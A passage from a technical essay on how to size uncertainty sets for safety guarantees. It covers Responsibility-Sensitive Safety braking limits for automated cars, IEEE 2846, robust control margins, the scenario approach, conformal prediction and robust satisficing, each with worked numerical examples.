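Another approach is to set fixed limits on what other road users may do and prove safety within them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a model of this kind, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), while working at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Their paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, starts from the fact that no car can guarantee it will never be in an accident. A car surrounded by others on a highway can't stop one of them from swerving into it. RSS therefore guarantees only that a car which follows its rules will never *cause* an accident.

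There are five rules, which formalize common sense about driving. A car mustn't hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where visibility is limited, and it must avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another. The first rule requires a minimum gap to the car ahead:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

The rear car's speed is vᵣ and the front car's is v_f. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

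Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s².

| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| vᵣρ | The rear car's travel during its response time, at its original speed | 10.0 m |
| ½aρ² | Extra travel if it is accelerating when the front car brakes | 0.25 m |
| (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b | Its stopping distance from the higher speed it has reached | 55.1 m |
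| −v_f² / 2B | The front car's own stopping distance, which adds to the available room | −25.0 m |

The required gap is 40.4 metres. A proof by induction shows that this is enough. No collision can happen while the gap is safe. When the gap is about to become unsafe, it still equals the required distance, so the rear car has room to respond and stop. The rear car therefore either regains a safe gap or stops without touching the front car, and the same argument applies from then on.

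Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to sideways movement, and show that there would be no collisions on a multi-lane road if every car followed the rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a computer theorem prover to check the part about following another car. The rule's soundness is therefore well supported, and the main doubt is about coverage, especially whether the car ahead might brake harder than B.

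### What a smaller braking limit saves and risks

If the designer assumes that the car ahead brakes at no more than 6 m/s², the required gap falls from 40.4 to 32.0 metres. With cars 5 metres long, a lane at this speed could carry about 1,940 cars an hour instead of 1,590. With no limit on the braking of the car ahead, the gap would be 65.4 metres and the lane would carry about 1,020 cars an hour. Even with a limit, RSS "tends to be overly conservative", according to *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (2025), which tests a modified version of the RSS distance on recorded traffic from Shanghai.

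Suppose the designer chose 6 m/s² and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car accelerates during its response time and then brakes no harder than 4 m/s². It needs 8.3 metres more than it has and hits the stationary car at 8.2 m/s, about 29 km/h. If it instead holds its speed during the response time, it is still 3 metres short and hits at 4.9 m/s. But if it brakes at just over 4.7 m/s², it stops in time even after accelerating.

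So with the smaller limit, the designer can no longer prove that there won't be a crash when the car ahead brakes at 8. A crash may still be avoided if there is slack in the other assumptions, for example if the brakes work better than the assumed minimum, but a wet road could use up that slack.

### Who decides what is reasonably foreseeable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set these limits. The closest thing to a common rule is IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering body IEEE, which requires developers to consider the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. IEEE's overview of the standard (2022) defines this as behaviour that is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

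The standard describes common driving scenarios and lists the quantities that a developer must bound in each one. When the automated vehicle follows another vehicle, for example, the developer must set a maximum for how hard the vehicle in front may brake. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the quantities include speed, response time and turning rate. The standard gives the bounds as symbols without numbers, so it determines the dimensions of the uncertainty set but leaves its size to the developer.

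When IEEE reviewed the rules in January 2022, it found only two regulations that set values for such assumptions. A German regulation allowed automated cars to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², which would require a gap of 45.4 metres in the example above. A United Nations regulation counted any demand by the system for braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for its RSS software, calls the values it lists "only suggestions and open for discussion".

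The definition is hard to turn into a number because it doesn't say how rare an event must be before developers can ignore it. The working group's literature review includes a maximum pedestrian running speed of 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of the fastest sprinter on record. That is technically possible but hardly credible at an ordinary crossing. Emergency braking is harder to dismiss because a large fleet will encounter it every day, even though a single driver may rarely see it.

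A limit that other drivers almost never exceed may also not be enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate with human drivers. If cars ahead exceeded the assumed braking limit once in 10,000 hours, and one such event in a thousand were fatal, there would be one death per ten million hours, 100 times the target rate. The researchers proposed RSS partly because demonstrating the target by test driving would take about 30 billion miles. A proof removes the need to test every driving decision this way, but only data can show how often other people exceed the limits.

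IEEE has since published a recommended practice for choosing the values, IEEE 3321 (IEEE, 2025). Released in April 2025, it covers how to identify the relevant scenarios, update the assumptions as a situation develops, and validate values against different performance targets. According to a status report by IEEE (2026), the working group released an amendment in May 2026 that extends the original standard to more scenarios and types of road user. The group also planned a workshop for July 2026 to consider new projects.

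Eight companies vote in the group: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Regulators sometimes attend as observers. These companies probably know as much about traffic as anyone, but several would also benefit commercially from smaller limits, which let a car drive less cautiously. IEEE adds that the standard leaves out errors in perception and prediction and doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system.

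### Limits from three hours of real traffic

Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, used the standard's method to derive bounds from drone recordings of a university campus in Aachen, Germany. The recordings last almost three hours and contain 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. A program treated each car in turn as the automated one, found the moments that matched four of the standard's scenarios, and recorded how the people around it moved. The most extreme value in each scenario became the bound.

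In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the vehicle ahead never braked harder than 2.01 m/s². The highest deceleration among cyclists, across 132 cases, was 2.46 m/s². Pedestrians walking ahead of a car reached 0.95 m/s², but there were only three of them, and Certad and colleagues warn that this figure may not be representative.

A braking limit of 2.01 m/s² would be dangerous in a safe-distance rule. For two cars at the campus speed limit of 50 km/h, with the other values from the earlier example, the required gap is about 23 metres if the car ahead may brake at 8 m/s². With a limit of 2.01 m/s², the RSS formula gives a gap of zero. The formula doesn't apply in this case because it compares only where the two cars stop. A follower with better brakes can hit the car ahead before either has stopped. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found and corrected this problem in *Autonomous Vehicles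 Meet the Physical World*, but their version still gives a gap of only about 1.5 metres.

The limit is so low because drivers rarely brake as hard as they can. It reflects their habits in ordinary traffic, but the rule must account for what they do in an emergency. Three hours of traffic is also a small sample. Even if the 328 cases were independent, seeing no emergency stop among them would be consistent with a rate of about one in 110.

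The same method can also produce limits that are far too cautious. It sets the weakest braking of a vehicle behind the automated car at 0.0001 m/s², at which a car travelling at 50 km/h would need more than 900 km to stop. The fastest pedestrian crossing the road was recorded at 8.2 m/s, faster than most people can sprint. The pedestrian may have been running that fast, but a single tracking error could also have produced this maximum.

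Larger collections do include dangerous moments. *Performance and Safety Evaluation of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Freeway Car-Following Scenarios* (2021) uses 6,146 episodes from Shanghai, 223 of them safety-critical. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how traffic will move, instead estimates braking and acceleration limits for the road users actually present from their past movements, partly to avoid excessive caution. This may improve predictions, but a driver who has braked gently so far could still brake hard if a child runs into the road.

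### Blame and safety

The reason to limit the set at all is that a car can't drive if it has to be safe whatever others do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if the car assumes no limit on how hard others can brake, it must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. Koopman and colleagues give the example of parked cars, any of which could hide a child about to run into the road. If automated cars assumed that every parked car did, there would be permanent gridlock. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) argues that avoiding every situation in which others could cause a collision is "neither meaningful nor possible".

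But RSS sets its limits according to responsibility, and a crash injures people regardless of who is to blame. If B is 6 and the driver ahead brakes at 8 once the gap has become unsafe, that driver has responded improperly under RSS's rules. Lowering B can therefore make crashes more frequent while making other drivers responsible for more of them.

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* tests the rules on 37 types of pre-crash situation, which represent about 99.4% of light-vehicle crashes in an American database. The aim is to show that a human would agree that a response was proper whenever it counts as proper under the model. This is a reasonable test of whether RSS assigns blame as people do, but it doesn't measure how often a car that follows the rules would crash.

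The main answer to the charge that RSS permits avoidable crashes is its fifth rule, which requires a car to avoid an accident if it can, even when another driver is at fault. In the earlier example, the rear car would have to brake at just over 4.7 m/s² if it could, rather than keep braking at 4 and hit the car ahead. The rule doesn't guarantee that the car can avoid an accident. The car also mustn't brake harder than B to avoid one, because the car behind it relies on that limit.

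Suppose the car ahead hits a fallen boulder and stops instantly. From a gap of 32.0 metres, the rear car would have to brake at 10.1 m/s² in the worst case, well above the limit of 6. From 40.4 metres it would need 7.3 m/s², within the limit of 8, if its tyres and the road allow it. The larger set gives some protection even against an event outside both sets.

### Different limits for different roads

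It is hard to find one limit for all conditions because braking depends so much on the road. *VLM-CASE* (2026) notes that parameters based on average human behaviour may be too risky in bad conditions and too cautious in normal ones. Koopman and colleagues calculate that at 90 km/h, a car on ice would need a gap of more than half a kilometre behind a car on a good surface. Other drivers wouldn't tolerate such a gap on a dry summer day.

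Koopman and colleagues also reject the compromise of using a "worst case" that holds only most of the time, which they say "simply buries the problem". Most vehicles aren't designed to brake harder than about 10 m/s², for example, but some on public roads probably can, perhaps because their owners have fitted better tyres or brakes.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the conditions a car may meet into many narrow sets, such as flat dry highway or icy hill, and proving a safe distance for each. The car switches between sets as it drives, and the remaining uncertainty is whether it has picked the right one. They accept that this might look like just moving the uncertainty elsewhere, but argue that it makes the problem more manageable. Engineers can test the worst case of each set on a real road, concentrate on common conditions, and use cautious limits everywhere else.

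A predictive controller also narrows its set by measurement, but a spring's stiffness stays constant, whereas the road surface can change while a car is braking to a stop. The car ahead may brake on a cleared strip of road while the tyres of the car behind, slightly to one side, are on ice. Koopman and colleagues therefore want the car to switch early, for example by adopting its icy-road limits before it crosses a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if it has detected no ice.

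## Sizing the set from samples: robust control and prediction sets

A car designer with three hours of traffic recordings has to set most limits by judgement. With more data, a designer can choose an acceptable risk and calculate the size of the uncertainty set from the recordings. The theorems behind this approach assume little about the probabilities, but they require a huge amount of data when the acceptable risk is very small. This section starts with robust control, where engineers first turned to random samples when the exact worst case proved too hard to compute.

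### The largest deviation a controller survives

A control engineer often starts with a finished controller and asks how large the uncertainty set could grow before the system might become unstable, rather than choosing a set first and designing for it. The *stability margin* is the largest deviation for which the system is certain to stay stable when every uncertain part can deviate by up to that much at once.

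Suppose disturbances in a feedback system die away at the rate 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + … + q₁₀), where each q is the deviation of one component from its nominal value. If the deviations add up to 1, disturbances no longer die away. In the worst case, all ten components deviate by 0.1 in the same direction, so the margin is 0.1.

For more complicated systems, engineers use the *structured singular value*, written μ (mu). They put the known part of the system in a matrix M and the uncertain parts in a second matrix Δ, with each feeding signals to the other. The system reaches the edge of instability when det(I − MΔ) = 0, and μ is defined as

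μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest allowed Δ for which det(I − MΔ) = 0)

M varies with signal frequency, and the margin is 1 divided by the largest μ across all frequencies. "Structured" refers to the zeros in Δ, which mean that one uncertain component can't directly affect another.

Ignoring those zeros makes the calculation easy, because the answer is then the largest singular value of M, which is the most that M can amplify any signal. This number is never below μ, so it gives a safe margin, but the margin can be much too small. For example, if M has rows (0, 100) and (0.01, 0), and two separate components have deviations δ₁ and δ₂, the determinant is 1 − δ₁δ₂. It can't reach zero unless at least one deviation is 1 or more, so the true margin is 1. The largest singular value is 100, which gives a margin of only 0.01, because it allows for a leak from one component to the other that can't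 happen.

Changing the units in which the signals are measured changes the singular value but doesn't affect stability, so engineers can tighten this bound by choosing the units that make the singular value smallest. In this example the best units give exactly 1. In larger problems a gap can remain, especially when the uncertain quantities are real numbers such as masses and stiffnesses. Computing μ exactly is NP-hard in general. According to *A Probabilistic Method for Nonlinear Robustness Analysis of F-16 Controllers* (2014), classical robustness problems are often enormously complex, and engineers rely in practice on approximations.

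### A larger margin at a small risk

In the 1990s Barmish and Lagoa, Tempo and colleagues, and others asked how much larger the margin could be if the engineer accepted a small probability of failure. It can often be much larger, as the F-16 paper also notes.

The ten-component system becomes unstable only when the deviations nearly line up. If they are independent and each is spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2, twice the margin, the probability of instability is about 0.25%. For a range of ±0.18, it is below 0.1%. An engineer who accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of instability can therefore allow deviations 80% larger than the margin.

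These figures depend on the distribution, which the engineer may not know. Barmish and Lagoa proved that the uniform distribution is the worst case among a wide class of distributions. Their result requires that the deviations be independent and symmetric, that large deviations be no more likely than small ones, and that the safe region be convex and symmetric. The uniform distribution is the worst case because any other distribution in the class is a mixture of uniform distributions over narrower ranges, which are safer.

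A real supply of parts could easily break these conditions. If the supplier sells the most accurate parts separately, large deviations become more likely than small ones among the rest. In the extreme case where every part deviates by −0.2 or 0.2 with equal probability, the risk rises from 0.25% to 5.5%. If a common cause such as temperature shifts all ten parts by the same amount, equally likely to be anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2, the risk is 25%.

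When the probability is too hard to calculate, the engineer can estimate it by simulation. The number of simulations doesn't have to grow with the number of uncertain parameters, an advantage that *A Statistical Theory for the Analysis of Uncertain Systems* (2007) emphasizes for its own method. A controller whose true risk of failure is above 1% has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 1,375 independent random tests, however many parameters are uncertain. This holds only if the engineer chose the controller before running the tests.

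### Designing with random samples

Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed a method in the 2000s that uses the samples to choose the design as well. In their *scenario approach*, the designer draws N independent samples of the uncertain quantities and finds the best design that satisfies the constraints for every sample. The list of samples replaces the uncertainty set. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) points out that N is the only thing to tune.

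Suppose the manager has recorded the average draw per heater on 99 days, and connects as many heaters as the supply could have carried on all of those days. That number depends only on the day with the highest draw. If the days are independent and follow the same distribution, tomorrow's draw is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 days, so the probability that it exceeds the highest recorded draw is at most 1%.

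Each record covers all the heaters on the same day, so it includes any effect cold weather has on them together. This method needs only the days to be independent, which is a big improvement on the Γ bounds' requirement that the heaters be independent of one another. Cold days tend to come in runs, though, so the days are not fully independent. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) explains that in predictive control each scenario can be a whole sequence of disturbances over the planning horizon, so the samples can also capture gusts that last several steps.

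The 1% is an average over all the sets of records the manager might have collected. An unlucky manager may have 99 mild days and a much higher risk. The scenario approach therefore uses two probabilities. The first, ε, is the acceptable risk that the decision violates its constraints in a new case. The second, β, is the chance that the samples are so unrepresentative that the true risk exceeds ε. If d is the number of decision variables, a sufficient number of samples is

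N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

With ten variables and β at one in a million, a risk of 1% requires about 4,800 samples, and a risk of one in a billion requires about 48 billion. Raising the confidence increases the number of samples much less, since lowering β from one in a million to one in a trillion adds only 58%.

More variables require more samples because they give the optimizer more freedom to fit the particular samples it has. In a convex problem with d variables, at most d samples determine the solution, and dropping the rest would not change it. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) gives an example with too few samples. The decision is a point that must stay inside a circle, so it must lie on the inner side of every line tangent to the circle. A solution that respected five randomly chosen tangent lines lay outside the circle,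 and a new random one had a 20% chance of ruling it out. Keeping the point a fixed distance inside each of the five lines removed the risk in this example.

The simple formula overestimates how many samples are needed. *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2026) uses it to calculate that limiting the risk to 0.1% with 99% confidence takes 11,211 samples, even with one variable. An exact calculation for one variable gives about 4,600. For ten variables, a sharper bound from Campi and Garatti lowers the earlier figure of 4,800 to about 3,300. But the number of samples still grows in proportion to 1/ε, and each sample adds a constraint to the problem.

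*Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling* (2024) is one attempt to reach low risks with fewer samples by rescaling the problem. No such method can work for every distribution. An event with a probability of one in a thousand is missing from 100 samples about 90% of the time, so the samples alone can't show how bad it is. Using fewer samples therefore requires an assumption that links rare events to common ones.

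A simulator can supply billions of samples, but they limit the risk only under the simulator's own distribution. Running the simulator longer doesn't show whether the world follows that distribution. The theorem also requires the constraints to be convex in the decision, as *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) states. The theory for nonconvex problems was less developed when *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) proposed an extension to some of them, and researchers are still working on it.

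### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* builds a set around a forecast. The planner first fits any forecasting model to some training data and sets aside n further cases for calibration. For each calibration case, the planner calculates a *score* that measures how far the outcome was from the forecast. The planner then chooses an acceptable miss rate α and finds the k-th smallest score, where

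k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The prediction set for a new case contains every outcome whose score would be no higher than this one.

Suppose the manager forecasts each day's average draw per heater and has 99 calibration days. For a miss rate of 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.6 kW and tomorrow's forecast is 10.2 kW, the set runs from 9.6 to 10.8 kW. The robust plan for this set has 92 heaters.

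The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be *exchangeable*, which means that every order of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it is among the k smallest with probability at least 1 − α. This holds however bad the forecasting model is, but a bad model produces high scores and therefore a wide set.

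The same argument limits how small the risk can be. If the manager wants a miss rate of 0.5% from 99 calibration days, k is 100, but there are only 99 scores, so the only valid set contains every possible outcome. In general, a manager with n calibration points can't certify a useful set at a risk below 1/(n + 1), because the new case has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the most extreme, and the records contain no information about how extreme it might be. Certifying a risk of one in a billion takes almost a billion calibration points.

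That is far fewer than the 48 billion samples the scenario approach requires, partly because the guarantee is weaker. The risk is bounded only on average over possible calibration data, like the manager's 1% above. With 99 points and a stated risk of 1%, there is about a 37% chance that the set built from those points has a true risk above 1%.

The guarantee also averages over situations. If 10% of days are stormy, a set with 90% coverage could contain the outcome on every calm day and miss it on every stormy one. A planner who cares about storms has to calibrate on stormy days separately, with far fewer records.

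### Choosing the size after seeing the results

Conformal prediction needs the miss rate in advance, and planners often pick 5% out of habit. Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, reverse the procedure. They take a set of a given size and estimate its risk as

(number of calibration misses + 1) / (n + 1)

The added 1 treats the unseen case as a miss, so the estimate never falls below 1/(n + 1). A similar formula estimates *regret*, the extra cost compared with a decision made with perfect foresight. The planner can then plot risk against regret for many set sizes and pick one.

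Zhou and Zhu tested this on four synthetic problems, including a small portfolio and a shortest route. With only ten calibration cases, the sizes chosen from the estimated curves were close to the best ones for the planner's stated preferences. Three standard methods with a target miss rate of 5% had few misses but high regret. The comparison is a little unfair because these methods did not use the planner's preferences, and they did well when the planner cared only about misses.

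The correction rarely changed which size the planner picked, but it affected the stated risk. The average estimates were at least as high as the true values in every trial with the correction, compared with at most half of the trials without it.

All of this assumes that the planner fixes the size before looking at the calibration results. Zhou and Zhu prove that the guarantee can fail otherwise. Suppose a planner tests 20 sets of different shapes on the same 50 records, and each set has a true risk of 10%, with misses independent across sets. On average, a set misses five records. But there is about a 50% chance that at least one set misses no more than one record, and the formula then gives that set a risk of 3.9% or less, although its true risk is still 10%. The planner picked the set because it happened to fit those 50 records, so the records and the next case are no longer exchangeable.

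The remedy is to recalibrate on data that played no part in the choice. Zhou and Zhu split the calibration data at random into two halves. The planner chooses a set using only the results from the first half, then calculates its risk from the second. In the example, 50 fresh records would contain about five misses, and the estimate would be about 12%. Splitting the data roughly doubles the smallest risk that the planner can certify. The second half can also be used only once, because a planner who dislikes its estimate and picks another set has let that data influence the choice.

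How much this matters depends on how many things the planner tunes. If the sets differ only in size, a standard inequality guarantees that, with 95% probability, the miss rates observed in 1,000 records will be within 4.3 percentage points of the true rates for all sizes at once. That margin may be tolerable for a target miss rate of 10%, but it is useless for a target of 0.1%.

### Learning the shape as well

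Two sets that cover the same share of outcomes can lead to better or worse decisions depending on their shape. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* describes a method that adjusts the sides of a polygon (or its higher-dimensional equivalent) to lower the decision's worst-case loss. It then sets the polygon's size by conformal calibration on fresh data.

One test uses the heating and cooling loads of 768 buildings, and the decision is how to divide a fixed amount of effort between controlling heating and controlling cooling. The table gives averages over 80 random splits of the data, with a coverage target of 90%.

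| Set | Coverage | Area | Worst-case cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 90.7% | 0.87 | 0.386 | 0.038 |
| Ball | 90.5% | 0.88 | 0.339 | 0.076 |
| Union of many small balls | 90.6% | 0.44 | 0.302 | 0.050 |
| Learned polygon, calibrated on the data that shaped it | 89.4% | 1.09 | 0.231 | 0.056 |
| Learned polygon, recalibrated on fresh data | 90.0% | 1.15 | 0.236 | 0.056 |

The recalibrated polygon has the largest area in the table, yet its worst-case cost, which is the cost the planner can promise, is 39% below the box's. Its learned shape extends a long way in directions that hardly affect the decision and stays narrow where an error would raise the cost sharply. Area is therefore a poor measure of conservatism. However, the box had lower regret, meaning that decisions based on it turned out better on average in this test.

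Skipping the recalibration did little harm here. Coverage fell only 0.6 percentage points short of the target. On the three main synthetic tasks it stayed slightly above 90%, but it fell below the target in a synthetic test with four uncertain outcomes instead of two. The polygons in the main tests had few adjustable features, so they had little room to overfit. I expect the problem to grow with more flexible sets, but these tests provide only slight evidence of that.

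### A budgeted set from a list of observations

A planner who prefers a budgeted set needs a way to choose the ranges and Γ. Fairbrother and colleagues calculate both from past observations, such as the travel times on every street on many mornings. Their simplest method sets each street's base to its lowest observed time and its range to the difference between its highest and lowest times. For each morning, it divides each street's time above its base by that street's range, then adds up the results. Γ is the largest of these sums, so the set contains every observed morning.

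Other budgeted sets may leave some observations outside, so Fairbrother and colleagues measure the fit with two factors. The first, α (not the miss rate above), is how much the planner must scale up the observations so that some mixture of them is at least as bad as any member of the budgeted set. The second, β, is how much the planner must scale up the budgeted set so that it has a member at least as bad as any observation. In their illustration, α is 1.18 and β is 1.32, for a product of 1.56.

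This product limits the loss from using the budgeted set instead of the list of observed mornings. The chosen route's worst time on the list is at most 1.32 times its worst time in the budgeted set. The route that is best for the list has a worst time in the budgeted set at least as long as the chosen route's, but at most 1.18 times its own worst time on the list. The chosen route's worst time on the list is therefore at most 56% longer than the best route's.

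Finding the best budgeted set is hard, and even calculating α is NP-hard. But the simple method took at most 21 seconds in synthetic tests with up to 100 coefficients and 100 observations. Its decisions were nearly optimal for the listed data. It also gave the best guarantees in a test on Chicago traffic, with 1,318 streets and up to 1,000 observations.

None of this guarantees that the set will cover the next morning. If the mornings are exchangeable, each street has a chance of about one in 1,001 of being slower than in all 1,000 records. With 1,318 streets, about 1.3 on average will be that slow, so the next morning could easily lie outside the set. A planner could get a coverage guarantee by conformal calibration. Each fresh morning's score would be the factor β needed to cover it, and the planner would enlarge the set by the appropriate quantile of these scores. The scores are easy to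 compute.

*When Is Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization Asymptotically Optimal?* (Dai and Ho, 2026) studies plans that the planner can partly adjust later. As the number of observations grows without limit, an existing method converges to the best possible plan if a technical condition holds. When deviations can go in only one direction, a budgeted set guarantees this condition as long as Γ isn't a whole number, so a planner might use 25.01 instead of 25. Because the result describes only the limit, a planner with 99 records can't use it to work out how large the risk is.

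### When the next case differs from the records

Every guarantee in this section assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the records. If the manager calibrates in summer and runs the heaters in winter, the proof is still valid, but the stated risk is no longer a reliable guide to the actual risk.

Small shifts matter most when the stated risk is tiny. If the change in conditions alters the probability of any event by at most one percentage point, a miss rate of 10% can rise to 11%, which is probably acceptable. But a miss rate of one in a million can rise to just over 1%, about 10,000 times the stated figure. To rely on the one-in-a-million rate, the planner would have to know that conditions had hardly changed.

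Zhou and Zhu suggest giving more weight to records that resemble the new conditions, and leave the details to future work. The weighting requires an estimate of how the conditions have changed, and it cannot help with conditions that are missing from the records.

The decision itself can also cause the shift. A navigation app's records might show that a side street is reliably quick, so the app sends thousands of drivers down it. The records describe the street without those drivers. Data collected while the app recommends the street would give a valid estimate of the risk of that recommendation. But if the app then changes its recommendation, traffic moves again and the new records are out of date too.

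A small trial may not reveal the problem, because a hundred extra drivers might not slow the street noticeably. Similarly, pedestrians may step out more boldly once they learn that automated cars always stop for them, which will happen only after such cars become common.

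## Limiting the damage outside the set

A planner can rarely be sure that the next case will resemble the records, so it also matters how badly the solution fails if the case differs. An ordinary robust solution may violate its constraints slightly or severely just outside the uncertainty set. Several methods limit how quickly performance deteriorates beyond the set, instead of enlarging it.

### A normal range and a limit beyond it

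*Extending Scope of Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski, 2006) gives the example of a communication network. Building a network that carries an exceptional surge of traffic with the same short delays as on an ordinary day would cost too much, but losing part of the surge would also be bad. A sensible design has short delays for typical traffic and longer, limited delays in a surge.

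They therefore treat the uncertainty set U as a normal range and require

violation(x, ζ) ≤ α × distance(ζ, U) for every physically possible ζ

Here x is the decision, ζ (zeta) is the uncertain data, and α is the maximum violation allowed per unit of distance from the normal range. Inside the range the distance is zero, so the constraint must hold. Researchers now call this the *globalized robust counterpart*. With α = 0, the constraint must hold for all physically possible data. As α grows without limit, the method becomes ordinary robust optimization over U.

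Suppose the building with the 1,000 kW supply has two possible heating plans, and the normal range runs from an average winter day to one that is 10 degrees colder. Plan A uses ordinary heaters, and its load rises by 10 kW for each degree the temperature drops. Plan B relies mostly on storage heaters, which charge at nearly the same rate in any weather, so its load rises by only 2 kW per degree.

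| Degrees below average | Plan A load (kW) | Plan B load (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 890 | 970 |
| 10 (edge of the normal range) | 990 | 990 |
| 15 | 1,040 | 1,000 |
| 30 (physical limit) | 1,190 | 1,030 |

Both plans are safe throughout the normal range and have the same worst load there. Plan A uses 80 kW less on an average day, so a manager who considered only that range would probably choose it. On the coldest possible day, however, Plan A exceeds the supply by 190 kW and Plan B by 30 kW. If α is 2 kW per degree, the largest excess allowed on a day 20 degrees outside the range is 40 kW, so only Plan B meets the limit.

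The condition covers infinitely many temperatures, but if the load rises linearly with temperature, the manager has to check only the edge of the range and the physical limit. Ben-Tal and colleagues show that a much wider class of linear problems also remains tractable. The designer can set a different α for each kind of data, such as domestic and international traffic, and can treat a deviation in one direction as more serious than an equal deviation in the other.

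### A target instead of a set size

The globalized counterpart still requires someone to choose a normal range. Long, Sim and Zhou, in *Robust Satisficing* (2022), do without one. (Sim also helped invent the budget of uncertainty, and "satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling for a good enough outcome.) The user sets a target τ (tau), such as the highest acceptable cost. The method then looks for the decision whose excess over the target grows most slowly as reality departs from the estimate. The simplest version in *Robust Satisficing* is

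minimize k subject to cost(x, z) ≤ τ + k × distance(z, ẑ) for every possible z

where ẑ is the nominal value of the uncertain quantity z. In the heating example, take the load as the cost, an average day as the nominal value and 1,000 kW as the target. Plan A then needs k = 6.3 and Plan B needs only k = 1, so the method picks Plan B. With a target of 950 kW, Plan B is unacceptable because it draws 970 kW even on an average day. The method then has to pick Plan A, with k = 8. A stricter target leaves less room for robustness, just as a smaller set does.

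Long and colleagues argue that a target can be more intuitive than a set size. That seems right for a business, where a manager probably finds it easier to say how much profit they would give up than how wrong a forecast might be.

Dropping the normal range is a serious loss for safety, because the formula requires a plan to meet the target only at the estimate. A Plan C that draws 1,000 kW on an average day and 1 kW more for each degree colder would have the same k as Plan B, but it would overload the supply on every day colder than average. A manager with a hard limit would have to set the target some way below that limit or use the globalized counterpart.

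The main version of the method compares probability distributions:

average cost under P ≤ τ + k × Δ(P, P̂) for every distribution P

P̂ is the distribution of the past data, and Δ is usually the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which values must move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance is 2 if every day is 2 degrees colder than in the records, and also if one day in ten is 20 degrees colder and the rest are unchanged.

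*Distributionally robust optimization* uses the same elements, but the planner picks a radius r and minimizes the worst average cost over every distribution within r of the data. The method doesn't limit the excess cost under distributions farther away than r.

Long and colleagues compared the two methods on a portfolio problem and on a lot-sizing problem, which involves deciding how much stock to hold across a network. Robust satisficing improved results more, on a variety of measures, when the solutions were tested on data not used to find them. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) goes further, stating that the satisficing solutions as a family dominated the robust ones. It also reports that Sim and others found a general advantage for satisficing in machine learning tasks when they tuned both methods by testing on held-out data. Most of this evidence comes from the method's developers, and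 good results on ordinary held-out data don't show how a decision would fare in a rare disaster.

Replacing a radius with a target can't explain the advantage by itself. By a standard duality argument, the worst average cost of decision x within radius r is the lowest value of kr + h(x, k) over k, where h(x, k) is the lowest target that x can meet with slope k. Distributionally robust optimization minimizes this sum over x and k, while robust satisficing minimizes k and keeps h at or below the target τ. If the problem is convex and only the objective is uncertain, both methods produce the same set of decisions as the radius and target vary, and each target corresponds to some radius.

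The methods do differ when constraints are uncertain. The portfolio in the test had to keep the average of its worst losses within a limit. The robust version must meet this limit for every distribution within the radius. The satisficing version must meet it only on the past data, and then restricts how fast any excess over the limit grows.

In that portfolio example, the method in *Robust Satisficing* considers the portfolios that meet the target return and the loss limit on past data, and picks the one whose largest holding is smallest. It does this because the distance adds up the errors in all the stocks' returns, and an error of a given size lowers the portfolio's return most when it falls on the largest holding. If that holding is 20% of the money, errors totalling 10 percentage points can lower the portfolio's return by at most 2 points.

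This rule treats forecasts for a steady stock and a volatile one as equally likely to be wrong, which is a strange assumption for a portfolio. The assumption comes from how distance is defined, so a user who no longer has to choose a set size still has to choose a sensible distance. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) uses a conformal score, which at least ties distance to how far outcomes fall from forecasts.

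### Reading the radius off a curve

People often complain that the radius in distributionally robust optimization is arbitrary. The designers of the drone controller that stayed too far from the wall, for example, set its radius by hand. Some radius would give the best results on new data, but *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) points out that nobody can compute it without knowing the true distribution. Planners often choose a radius large enough that the set should contain the true distribution with 95% confidence. In *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim see no reason why that percentage should lead to good decisions.

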